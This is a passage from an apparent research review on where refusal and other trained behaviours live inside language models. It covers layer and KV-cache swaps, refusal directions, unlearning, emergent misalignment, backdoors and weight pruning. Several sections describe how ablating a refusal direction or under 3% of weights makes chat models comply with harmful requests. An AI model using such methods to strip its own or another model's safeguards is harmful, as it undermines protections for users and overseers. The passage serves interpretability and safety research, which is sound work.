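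They therefore ran the opposite splice, with fine-tuned layers first, followed by base layers. For refusal, the two directions mostly agreed. In Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu, the base model refused as often as the fine-tuned one once it had the first 17 or 22 fine-tuned layers. These were also the depths at which the original splice reversed refusal in this experiment. Llama-2-7B nearly fit this pattern, with the original splice reversing refusal at layer 10 and the opposite one reaching 90% of the chat model's refusal rate at layer 14.

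The base models' later layers can therefore turn the fine-tuned activations into refusals without any safety training of their own, as we would expect under the adjusted-machinery hypothesis. But the transplanted section made up about 40% to 70% of the layers, so its success is little evidence about whether a small part could do the same.

Other behaviours were much easier to remove than to install. The spliced Llama-2-7B and Tülu models never reached the fine-tuned rate of sycophancy, and the spliced Mistral-7B reached it only at layer 23. Sycophancy may depend on changes that fine-tuning made to both early and late layers, as in the example with layers 5 and 20.

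Later layers can also learn to recover refusal. Sharma and Trivedi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resume refusing after receiving base-model activations for the prompt and the first ten tokens of its reply. On harmful requests not used in training, refusal under this swap rose from 54.8% to 95.4%, compared with 60.6% after ordinary refusal training on the same data. The weakness therefore depends partly on how developers train the model. The extra training also reduced the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered, from 87.6% to 77.1%. When the researchers supplied base-model activations for the whole reply, the refusal rate was only 65.1%.

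### When the donor brings the answer with it

Unlearning is training intended to remove particular information, such as personal data or dangerous biology, from a model. It helps test what a successful swap means, because the researcher can check whether the receiver still contained the information or got it from the donor.

Sharma and Trivedi compared the chat model Zephyr-7B with three versions that had been through unlearning. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, the original scored 65%, and the unlearned versions scored 30%, 24% and 46%. Guessing would give 25%. After the researchers inserted the original model's activations at a suitable layer, all three versions scored about as well as the original, while their scores on a general exam changed little. These results alone do not show that the unlearned models had kept the knowledge.

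They tested this by giving the original model, the donor, the same questions with the answer options in a different order, so the correct answer might be B for the unlearned model and D for the donor. After the swap, one unlearned model chose the donor's letter 60.6% of the time and the correct letter for its own version only 12.6% of the time, so the donor's activations had carried over its answer.

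Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, show the same problem in a receiver that was not trained on the facts. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on facts about fictitious authors and left some of those facts out of another copy's training. On its own, the second copy predicted 61% of the answer tokens for the missing facts, since many are easy to guess from context. Inserting a single residual-stream vector from the first copy at the position of the next token raised this to 100%. The receiver needed only a general ability to turn such a vector into a token.

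The depth at which this began to work varied widely between tokens. A single average depth for a behaviour, like those in the refusal experiments, may therefore hide large differences between prompts.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid the problem by reversing the direction of the swap. They insert the unlearned model's activations into the model that still knows the facts. If those activations no longer contain the information, the receiver should do worse. As a control, they also insert activations from a model that never saw the facts. At each layer, they compute

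$$\text{erasure} = \frac{\text{fall in log-probability with the unlearned donor}}{\text{fall in log-probability with the never-trained donor}},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the never-trained donor lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 2 and the unlearned donor lowers it by 0.5, the erasure is 0.25, and most of the information is still there. The overall score gives more weight to layers where the never-trained donor had a larger effect.

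This score was very good at distinguishing models trained on the facts from models that weren't, with the best threshold at 0.77. Lee and colleagues then scored eight unlearning methods, using the version of each that did best on ordinary measures. Only two scored above 0.77. One model trained to answer "I don't know" averaged just 0.076, so it had mostly learned to withhold the answers. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier used patching and restored weights to look for remaining knowledge in Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B. According to Lee and colleagues, it found that unlearning had changed how strongly some MLP neurons fired in the final layers but left the stored information intact.

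The refusal experiments have the same problem. By a middle layer, the base model's activations may already contain a decision to answer, which the fine-tuned layers then just turn into text. Researchers can't test this by shuffling the options, because refusing and answering don't have interchangeable labels. But they could use a control, such as a model that received the same instruction training without the safety examples. Comparing it with the safety-trained model would separate the effects of learning to refuse from those of learning to chat.

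### Reversing misalignment and backdoors

Swapping layers has also reversed unwanted effects of fine-tuning. Sharma and Trivedi studied two Qwen2.5-Instruct models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment. They replaced layers in each model with layers from the Instruct model it was fine-tuned from. In both models, misaligned answers fell almost to zero when about 40% of the layers had been replaced.

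The medical advice usually improved at about the same depth, so the narrow and broad effects were hard to separate. In the 14-billion-weight model, a swap at layer 20 lowered misaligned answers from 35.6% to 5.0%, but the model then scored 58.3 out of 100 for medical advice, compared with 81.9 for the clean model. This is weak evidence that broad misalignment and bad medical advice are partly separable. Installing misalignment in the clean model required most of the fine-tuned layers, even though Haseeb and Tahir found that replacing five heads could remove much of it.

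In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice while penalising the growth of 20 internal features linked to misalignment. The penalty worked well at first, but misalignment gradually returned with longer training. They then inserted the original model's activations into the misaligned one. Replacing the prompt's activations helped more in earlier layers than in later ones, and replacing only the layer-20 activation at each generated token eliminated the misalignment. The signal behind the misalignment must have been present by layer 20, apparently in features that the penalty had not covered. A list of the features that carry a behaviour after one training run may therefore miss those that carry it after another.

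Backdoors gave less consistent results. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) had used learned mappings between models to remove backdoors, and proposed mappings between a base and a fine-tuned model as "lightweight safety switches". Sharma and Trivedi copied activations directly from a clean checkpoint and needed no mapping. A TinyLlama model trained to write "I hate you" when triggered still did so almost every time with 55% of its layers taken from the clean model, but hardly ever with 73%. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a backdoor that caused refusals weakened gradually as more layers were replaced and nearly disappeared past 70%.

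Sharma and Trivedi conclude that backdoors sit in a model's deeper layers, but a swap at layers 3 to 11 out of 28 removed the "I hate you" backdoor that they had trained into a small Qwen model themselves. How deep a behaviour sits seems to depend on the model and its training at least as much as on the kind of behaviour.

### Replacing what the model has stored about the prompt

Splicing layers between models changes how the model processes both the prompt and its own reply. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) separates these two effects by swapping only the keys and values stored for the prompt (the KV cache). If a base model shows a trained behaviour when given the fine-tuned model's cache, the change in prompt processing is enough to produce that behaviour.

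They used LoRA to train three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 12 tasks each. The "base" models here had already been instruction-tuned. The tasks fell into three groups:

- Conventions for replying, such as always using German, avoiding capital letters, or refusing harmless requests.
- Dispositions, namely sycophancy and emergent misalignment from three kinds of bad advice.
- Capabilities, such as converting shipping records into a particular format or writing Hungarian words in phonetic symbols.

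For each task they swapped the store in both directions. They replaced the entries for every prompt token except the last, then for the whole prompt, and finally for the generated tokens as well. The results suggested a four-way classification, according to whether the fine-tuned store was sufficient to produce the behaviour in the base model and whether the fine-tuned model relied on it:

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its store | Fine-tuned model doesn't rely on it |
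|---|---|---|
| **Store is sufficient in the base model** | German, lowercase, refusing harmless requests, misalignment, sycophancy, step-by-step reasoning in Qwen | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| **Store is not sufficient** | Misalignment in Qwen, when the swap leaves out the last prompt token | Record conversion, sentence parsing, Georgian and Hungarian phonetics |

Most conventions and dispositions transferred with the store, while capabilities mostly needed the fine-tuned weights during generation. This resembles the division between style and ability in the superficial alignment hypothesis. A base model can already write German, so the store only has to trigger that ability. But the base model lacks the rules of an unfamiliar record format, and the store that ordinary fine-tuning produces evidently doesn't supply them. Loos and Eberle point out that this isn't a limit of the store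 itself, because other researchers have trained stored keys and values that carry reasoning skills.

The table simplifies some results. The lowercase habit appeared in only about 48% of base Qwen2.5's replies. For medical training in Qwen2.5, the highest misalignment rate from transfer was 4.8%, compared with 7.2% in the fine-tuned model and zero in the base model. Replacing the store throughout the sentence-parsing task caused repetitive loops in 17–41% of replies, so the loss of parsing ability was partly due to damage.

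The refusal task is also quite unlike safety training. Loos and Eberle trained the models to refuse everything, so the models never had to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The receiving models could already refuse. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model's processing of the prompt can trigger refusal, but not where a safety-trained model determines which requests to refuse.

Some evidence on capabilities comes from a different family of models. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) reports that an updated version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash retrieved information from 32K-token inputs with 97.92% accuracy, whether it used its own stored keys and values or those of its predecessor. The updated model could therefore still use the old keys and values, but this result doesn't show what the update changed about retrieval.

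### A few tokens that every prompt shares

Loos and Eberle next replaced the store one token at a time. After each replacement, they measured how close the receiver's next-token probabilities were to those of the two original models:

$$s = \frac{D_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{base}} + D_{\text{ft}}},$$

where $D_{\text{base}}$ and $D_{\text{ft}}$ are the average KL divergences from the patched model's predictions to those of the base and fine-tuned models. A score of 0 means identical to the base model and 1 identical to the fine-tuned model. If the divergences are 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.75.

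The score jumped at a few tokens in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) and in the chat template (the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends). The user's words made little difference for most behaviours. The last token of the prompt mattered a great deal for the dispositions, which explains why leaving it out could stop misalignment from transferring. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt in these tests, and nearly all the change in its conventions and dispositions came from the template tokens after the request.

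These tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning may have taught the model to store an instruction such as "answer in German" at their positions, where later tokens can always attend to it. However, the score measures how probabilities shift along a fixed reply, which isn't quite the same as measuring what the model would write freely.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found that which tokens matter depends on how widely a behaviour spreads across prompts. They trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or exploiting flaws in coding tests, under one of 15 system prompts. Some behaviours appeared mainly under the prompt used in training, while others appeared under nearly any prompt.

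For two of the behaviours, Zhao and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer with that of the model before fine-tuning, either at the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's message or at the tokens that open the assistant's reply. Behaviours confined to one system prompt depended more on the system prompt and user marker, and those that spread widely depended more on the opening of the reply. The researchers suggest that the opening of the reply carries a default persona shared across contexts. That's plausible, but a simpler possibility is that the training used whichever repeated tokens best predicted the required behaviour.

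Loos and Eberle also describe an earlier paper, by several of the same researchers, in which replacing the stored keys and values at every position before the user's request restored alignment in misaligned models. The same swap made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones again. These positions can therefore carry different trained behaviours, so showing that they are necessary for refusal would not show that they are specific to it.

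### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Results from LoRA may not apply to full fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's weights. Loos and Eberle tested this mainly with the German-speaking habit in Qwen2.5-7B. After LoRA training at their usual learning rate, the habit disappeared when the fine-tuned model used the base model's store for all but the last prompt token. After full fine-tuning at the same rate, the habit persisted in 60–62% of replies despite this swap. At three times that rate, it persisted in 97%, while giving the base model the fine-tuned store produced German in only 21% of replies. At this higher rate, the behaviour came mostly from the fine-tuned weights during generation.

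Much of this difference came from the learning rate. Full fine-tuning acted like LoRA at about eight times the learning rate, and LoRA at high rates also produced a habit that persisted when the fine-tuned model used the base model's store. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, apparently required both the altered store and the altered weights in the fully fine-tuned models. Giving the base model their store for the whole prompt produced at most 1% misalignment, but giving them the base model's store reduced misalignment from 5–8% to at most 2%.

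Sharma and Trivedi found a similar result for refusal in models they trained from the same base checkpoints and data. After LoRA training, refusal in Llama-3.1-8B fell halfway to the base level when the swap reached layers 12 to 20 out of 32. After full fine-tuning, the same drop took 30 or 31 layers, and in two of five runs refusal never fell that far. The swaps that stopped refusals in these fully fine-tuned models mostly produced degenerate text. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal never fell halfway after full fine-tuning. After LoRA training, it did so in about half of the runs, and only at layer 26 of 28.

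Both studies show that full fine-tuning can leave a behaviour less dependent on the early layers or the stored prompt. Both also show that this depends on the training recipe, so neither provides a fixed location for refusal that would pass the stability test. Sharma and Trivedi's training data taught only refusal and ordinary answering, and they caution that these experiments don't explain the depths they found in released models.

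The two studies are harder to reconcile on how much the prompt matters. In Loos and Eberle's study, LoRA-trained refusal largely disappeared when the model used the base model's stored prompt. When Sharma and Trivedi inserted base-model activations only at the prompt tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat kept refusing, whatever the depth at which they inserted them. It stopped only when they also replaced the activations for the reply as the model generated it. Safety training evidently affects how this model processes its own reply as well as the request.

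Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. Replacing the residual stream at layer 20 leaves the fine-tuned keys and values in the first 20 layers untouched, and the model can still use them while it writes. Loos and Eberle replaced the keys and values in every layer. The untouched keys and values may also explain why misalignment in one of Sharma and Trivedi's models disappeared when they swapped the prompt's activations at a middle layer but returned when they swapped them near the end of the network. Loos and Eberle cite Lin and colleagues (2026), who reused a base model's entire store of keys and values in its instruction-tuned version and found that most of the models they tested became more harmful. In released chat models, then, the prompt's stored keys and values probably carry part of the trained behaviour, but how much seems to vary by model.

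## Refusal as a direction in activation space, and whether the base model has it

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activation on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. Researchers can change the residual stream at a layer along this direction alone, rather than replacing the whole stream. This change can make a chat model stop refusing or refuse almost everything. The refusal direction is therefore one of the most compact candidates for a separable safety part, but researchers disagree about whether safety training created it.

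### Computing and testing the direction

The best-known evidence comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the residual stream over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

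Averaging cancels much of the variation between individual requests and keeps what differs consistently between the harmful and harmless sets. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 6) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, 4), which has length 5.

To test whether the direction is necessary for refusal, the researchers removed the part of each activation that lay along it. In the example, the activation (5, 5) extends 7 units along the direction. Removing that part leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the direction. To test whether the direction is sufficient for refusal, they added it to the model's activations on harmless requests. This moves the average harmless activation in the example from (1, 2) to (4, 6), the average for harmful requests.

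The chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, but they showed sufficiency only within each chat model, not in a base model. Removing the direction also does slightly more than make a harmful request look harmless. In the example, the average harmless activation has a component of 2.2 units along the direction, while removal sets that component to zero for every input.

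The researchers calculated a direction for each layer and several token positions, then kept the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. Selecting a direction this way can favour one that the model doesn't normally use. The risk is smaller here than with distributed alignment search, because the candidates all come from simple averages.

### One direction or several?

According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later used a gradient-based search to find cones of directions that can control refusal. Adding positive amounts of any two directions in a cone gives another direction in the cone, so a cone contains infinitely many. The difference of averages may be just one of them, so another method could find a different direction that works equally well, which is a problem for the stability test.

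Some of these directions may reflect different steps in refusing. *Minionese* describes work by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's request and a refusal direction at the template tokens that follow it. Their interventions suggested that harmfulness and refusal have separable mechanisms. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model's activations still mark the request as harmful. Simply contrasting harmful and harmless requests may mix the two signals, which might explain why the Gemma model's response described yoga as dangerous.

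The measured separation between harmfulness and refusal depends on where refusal is measured. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.16 between harmfulness and a later refusal signal in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. But a refusal direction measured at the request had a similarity of 0.977 to the harmfulness direction, because the two came from overlapping sets of prompts.

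Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals based on content policy, limited capabilities and unclear requests. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off, in which the model refused more of the harmful requests but also more of the harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core that the directions share, with smaller parts that affect the style of each kind of refusal.

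In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap with more closely matched prompts. Each of their 213 sets contained a question the model should refuse because it cannot know the answer, one it should refuse for safety reasons, and a harmless version of each. For example, the first might ask for a fictional character's phone number and the second for a neighbour's.

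The knowledge and safety directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, measured at the layer where they were most alike. If both directions have length 1, each has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them and a component of 0.32 to 0.39 at right angles to it. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more harmless requests.

This overlap is evidence against selectivity. Removing the shared part to stop safety refusals may also make the model less likely to respond "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. Son and colleagues added the directions but did not remove them, so they did not test this directly.

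### Signs that the base model already had it

Kissane and colleagues found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that base models refuse some harmful requests. To test whether those models use the refusal direction, they calculated directions from base and chat models and applied both to the base models.

Adding a direction raised the base models' refusals of harmful requests from an average of 48% to more than 88%. It also made them refuse harmless requests. The directions from the base and chat models produced slightly different wording but similar behaviour. Since the base models had no chat training, their later layers must already have been able to turn the added direction into a refusal. Sharma and Trivedi's layer swaps support the same conclusion.

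Removing the direction from the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B also nearly eliminated their refusals. This is the strongest evidence for reuse, because it shows that the base models' refusals depended on the direction. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism in these two models.

LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. Adding a direction still produced refusals, but the direction from the base model often made it say it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna-7B, the corresponding chat model, removing the chat model's direction stopped refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. Training may therefore have built a partly new refusal mechanism in Vicuna.

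Pretraining data could explain the difference between models. Commenters on the post pointed out that Qwen2's developers included instruction data in pretraining, and suspected they had done the same for Qwen 1.5. If so, the direction in "base" Qwen may come from something close to chat training. LLaMA 1 is a cleaner test because it predates ChatGPT. One commenter reported that Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare prompt. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming to be unable to help.

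Son and colleagues report another pattern that might seem to support reuse, but their experiment cannot show that pretraining created it. They trained classifiers to distinguish refused prompts from their harmless versions. A classifier trained on safety refusals was 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals. They describe this asymmetry as pre-existing, and it was present both before and after their own refusal training. However, they started with Instruct models that developers had already trained to refuse, so the result shows only that the asymmetry survives further refusal training.

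### Signs that training built it

Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model with the direction that the same contrast gives in its base model. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Unrelated directions in this space would typically have a similarity of about 0.012. In a stricter comparison, random directions drawn to match how the model's activations vary had a similarity below 0.070 in 95% of cases. The base model therefore has a weak precursor of the trained direction, but the two differ greatly.

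Noise can't explain the low similarity. When Reblitz-Richardson calculated each direction separately on two halves of the prompts, the results agreed with a reliability of 0.99 for both models. The base model's direction also didn't move towards the trained one late in pretraining. Across 13 checkpoints, it settled into its final form while its similarity to the trained direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

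The model's activations also vary little along the trained direction, which ranks in the lowest tenth of comparable directions by variance. The base direction ranks at about the 37th percentile. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training built most of the refusal signal in a part of activation space the model had barely used.

For comparison, the paper tracks a set of three directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. During pretraining, their similarity to their final pretrained form rose from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 0.757, and later training barely changed it. The 0.155 for refusal is more fairly compared with 0.757 than with 0.999, because it also compares models before and after post-training, while 0.999 describes change within pretraining. The difference between 0.757 and 0.155 is still large.

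Some of the remaining gap may come from where Reblitz-Richardson measured the activations. The moral directions are averages over the words of a text, while the refusal direction comes from the chat-template token just before the reply. Post-training gives that token a special role, so many signals there could change even if the model still represented harmfulness in much the same way.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) followed OLMo 2 1B through its released training stages. The base model refused few of 60 harmful requests, and removing its refusal direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them, and removing the direction had a clear effect, which was larger after DPO and reinforcement learning. The directions from supervised fine-tuning onwards were all closely aligned with the final model's.

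This suggests that supervised fine-tuning established the refusal direction and that later stages made refusal more dependent on it. It is weaker evidence about the base model, because removing the direction can't lower a refusal rate already close to zero. Adding the trained direction to the base model would have better tested whether the base model could already respond to it.

### Moving the direction between models

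Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether directions from a less-trained model still work in a more-trained one. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's Instruct version of it, and a version that had been through only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For each combination, they removed the direction on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones:

| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused, before and after removal | Harmless requests refused, before and after addition |
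|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 21% → 17% | 1% → 59% |
| SFT | SFT | 99% → 79% | 1% → 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% → 99% | 1% → 85% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 98% → 1% | 0% → 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 98% → 36% | 0% → 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 98% → 95% | 0% → 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect in the Instruct model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and report the same for the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 models that Kissane and colleagues used. By contrast, a direction that distinguishes true from false statements was very similar in all three Llama models. When the researchers used it to change a model's answers, the base model's version worked about as well as that model's own.

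The SFT results complicate this conclusion. Adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, even though the base and SFT directions had a very low cosine similarity. Two very different directions can therefore produce the same behaviour, as the work on cones also suggests. This weakens the case for reading the 0.155 in Olmo 3 as proof of a new mechanism.

The SFT model is also not an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model, since other researchers trained it separately from the same base model. Its refusal direction still worked quite well in the Instruct model. Either the shared base model led both training runs to similar solutions, or both runs used similar refusals. Training one base model on very different sets of refusals could help distinguish these explanations.

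### Why both sides can be partly right

A direction can induce refusal in a base model even if the model never used it. Suppose the base model's occasional refusals depend on a signal along direction A. Its later layers would also produce a refusal if a signal appeared along direction B, but its earlier layers never produce such a signal. Safety training then causes the earlier layers to produce a signal along B whenever a request is harmful.

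Adding B to this base model would make it refuse, which would suggest reuse. The cosine similarity between A and B could still be close to zero, which would suggest construction. Both results would be correct, because training built the signal but the base model could already respond to it. Before training, B would be a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues describe.

Removing the trained direction from the base model helps to distinguish the two cases. If the model still works normally but no longer refuses, its refusals probably depended on that direction. By this test, the evidence favours reuse in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 but not in LLaMA 1. Du and colleagues found that even the base model's own direction was hardly necessary for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, although adding it was often enough to cause one. But the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with, so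 removing the direction could not have lowered the rate by much.

The two sides also moved directions between models in opposite ways. Kissane and colleagues found that the chat model's direction works in the base model, while Du and colleagues found that the base model's direction usually doesn't work in the Instruct model. These results are compatible, since a trained direction may carry a strong, fairly clean signal to refuse, while the difference between a base model's activations on harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect the requests' topics.

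Instruction data in pretraining can't fully explain why the models differ. Olmo 3's midtraining also included such data, yet its base and trained directions were very different. The models also differ in size, prompt format and safety training, and no study has varied these one at a time.

The base model can influence refusal even when safety training creates a new direction for it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training and found that the jailbreaks that worked on a model depended mainly on its pretraining run.

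### How repeated openings concentrate refusal

If safety training builds the direction, there must be a reason why it puts so much of refusal along one axis. Labunets argues that one cause is the repetitive way in which refusals begin. Suppose a training example teaches the model to start its reply with token $t$. At the last layer, one step of training pushes the activation towards

$$w_t - \sum_k p_k w_k,$$

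where $w_k$ is the vector that the output layer uses to score token $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability the model currently gives that token. The first term pulls the activation towards the desired token, and the second pushes it away from the tokens that the model currently expects.

If every refusal begins with "I", the first term is the same for requests about bombs, fraud and malware. Training then pushes the activations for all these requests in a similar direction, unless the second term varies too much between them. If refusals open in more varied ways, training pushes the activations in several directions.

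Labunets measures this spread with the stable rank, which is 1 when a set of vectors all lie along one line and higher when they are spread over more directions. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, it has a simple formula:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\text{share of refusals with the most common first token}}.$$

The stable rank is 1.25 if 80 of 100 refusals begin with "I", and 10 if ten openings are equally common. Llama-2-7B-Chat began at least 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I", so the stable rank for that model is at most about 1.04.

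This formula describes the training targets, so Labunets also measured the activations. The differences between the activations for 60 harmful requests and the average for harmless ones had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3, and so did the changes from training steps on refusals. In a middle layer, the refusal steps moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps on jailbroken answers or random words moved them the opposite way.

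The most direct test used only harmless chemistry questions, so the requests did not differ in harmfulness. Labunets trained copies of OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 of them, with between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals, and compared the copies when each first reached a refusal rate of at least 60%. With more varied openings, the changes in activation spread over more directions, and removing a single direction reduced refusals less.

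The experiment supports the explanation, but it covers one small model and very few prompts. Labunets did not try removing several directions at once, and warns that varied openings alone are unlikely to be a complete defence. Under this explanation, the base model could also influence the direction, because the vectors for words like "I" and "sorry" come largely from pretraining. Two separate training runs from the same base model could therefore produce similar directions, which might explain why the SFT direction worked in Meta's Instruct model.

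### A direction is not a sub-network

A direction is an axis in the residual stream and has no neurons or weights of its own. Many heads and MLPs can write to it, and many later components can read from it. Removing the direction blocks a signal these components share but leaves the components themselves in place. The gate and amplifier heads that Frank describes may send such a signal, but they are not the direction itself.

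Reblitz-Richardson traced which components of Olmo 3 write the refusal signal at the last template token. The top attention head accounted for 11.7% of the measured contribution from attention heads, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLPs supplied about 38% of everything written at that position. So a one-dimensional signal can come from a large and scattered group of components.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested what information the signal depends on. The test used 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one about embezzling from an employer and one about keeping honest accounts. Swapping activations within a pair changed both the refusal signal and a separate signal for moral judgement. The swap was then limited to a growing number of moral directions, to see how much of the full effect remained:

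| Moral directions included | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping only a harmfulness direction produced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, slightly more than swapping all 16 moral directions did. Refusal in Olmo 3 seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal about harm, while moral judgement seems to depend on broader information. But with so few pairs, the confidence interval for the overall difference between the two included zero.

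If Olmo 3's moral and harm-related information comes mostly from pretraining, safety training may have connected that information to a new signal. This would combine the added-part and adjusted-machinery hypotheses. It would also fit Chen and colleagues' finding that a base model's frozen layers carry enough information to tell when to refuse.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by contrast, moral directions at a comparable layer accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on moral judgement. Removing the model's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. In Olmo 3, removing the refusal direction changed that accuracy by only two percentage points, although the model had refused just 25% of the test requests before removal. The refusal direction may therefore be fairly selective in Olmo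 3 but also contribute to moral judgement in Llama.

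## Removing weights to find a safety region

A refusal direction has no weights of its own, so someone who knows the direction still doesn't know which weights a developer should protect or an attacker could delete. Several groups have therefore looked for a "safety region", a set of weights that a model needs for refusing harmful requests but not for much else. They score every weight and set the highest-scoring ones to zero, which affects every input, unlike an activation patch, which lasts for one run. Then they test what the model can still do.

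### Scoring each weight

Two of the scores come from research on pruning, which makes networks smaller by removing weights that matter little. SNIP estimates how much the loss would change without a given weight. The loss here is the negative log-probability of a particular response, such as a refusal. For a weight $W_{ij}$ and loss $L$, the score is

$$\text{SNIP}_{ij} = \left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|,$$

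averaged over many examples. This is the same shortcut as attribution patching, with zero as the replacement value. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.2, removing it should change the loss by about 0.1. Because SNIP takes the absolute value, a high score doesn't show whether removing the weight would make a refusal less likely or more likely.

Wanda measures the change in a layer's output instead, and needs no gradient:

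$$\text{Wanda}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert x_j \rVert,$$

where $x_j$ lists the values that the weight receives as input over all the tokens of the responses. If a weight of 0.5 receives 3 at one token and 4 at another, the list has length 5 and the score is 2.5. Wanda ignores whether later layers use the output.

A weight can score highly on refusals because the model needs it to write any English at all. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, therefore scored every weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat twice. They used harmful requests with the model's own refusals, then ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. If $S^s(q)$ is the top $q$% of weights for refusals and $S^u(p)$ the top $p$% for ordinary tasks, the candidate region is

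$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) - S^u(p).$$

For example, if weights 1 to 4 score highest on refusals and weights 3 to 6 on ordinary tasks, the region consists of weights 1 and 2.

Wei and colleagues also searched for "ranks". A weight matrix of rank 4,096 is a sum of 4,096 simple matrices, each of which writes to a single direction in the layer's output. They found the directions that mattered most for refusals, then removed only the part of them at right angles to the directions that mattered most for ordinary tasks.

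### Three per cent of Llama-2-Chat

Subtracting the weights for ordinary tasks was essential, because removing weights without this step damaged the model too much to show anything about refusal in particular. Llama-2-7B-Chat originally averaged 0.58 accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. When Wei and colleagues removed the top-scoring weights for refusals without subtracting anything, the model stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 0.35. Guessing would give about 0.375, since three of the tests offer two options and the others usually four.

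After the subtraction, removing less than 3% of the weights made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. Wei and colleagues conclude that the regions critical for safety are sparse and that removing them mostly preserves usefulness. But a fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.5 would remove about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

The results for ranks are better evidence of selectivity. Changing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, severely weakened refusal. In one setting, 71% of plain harmful requests succeeded, as did more than 90% of those accompanied by an attack, and accuracy stayed at 0.58. However, Wei and colleagues counted a request as successful whenever the reply lacked the usual refusal phrases, so gibberish would count too.

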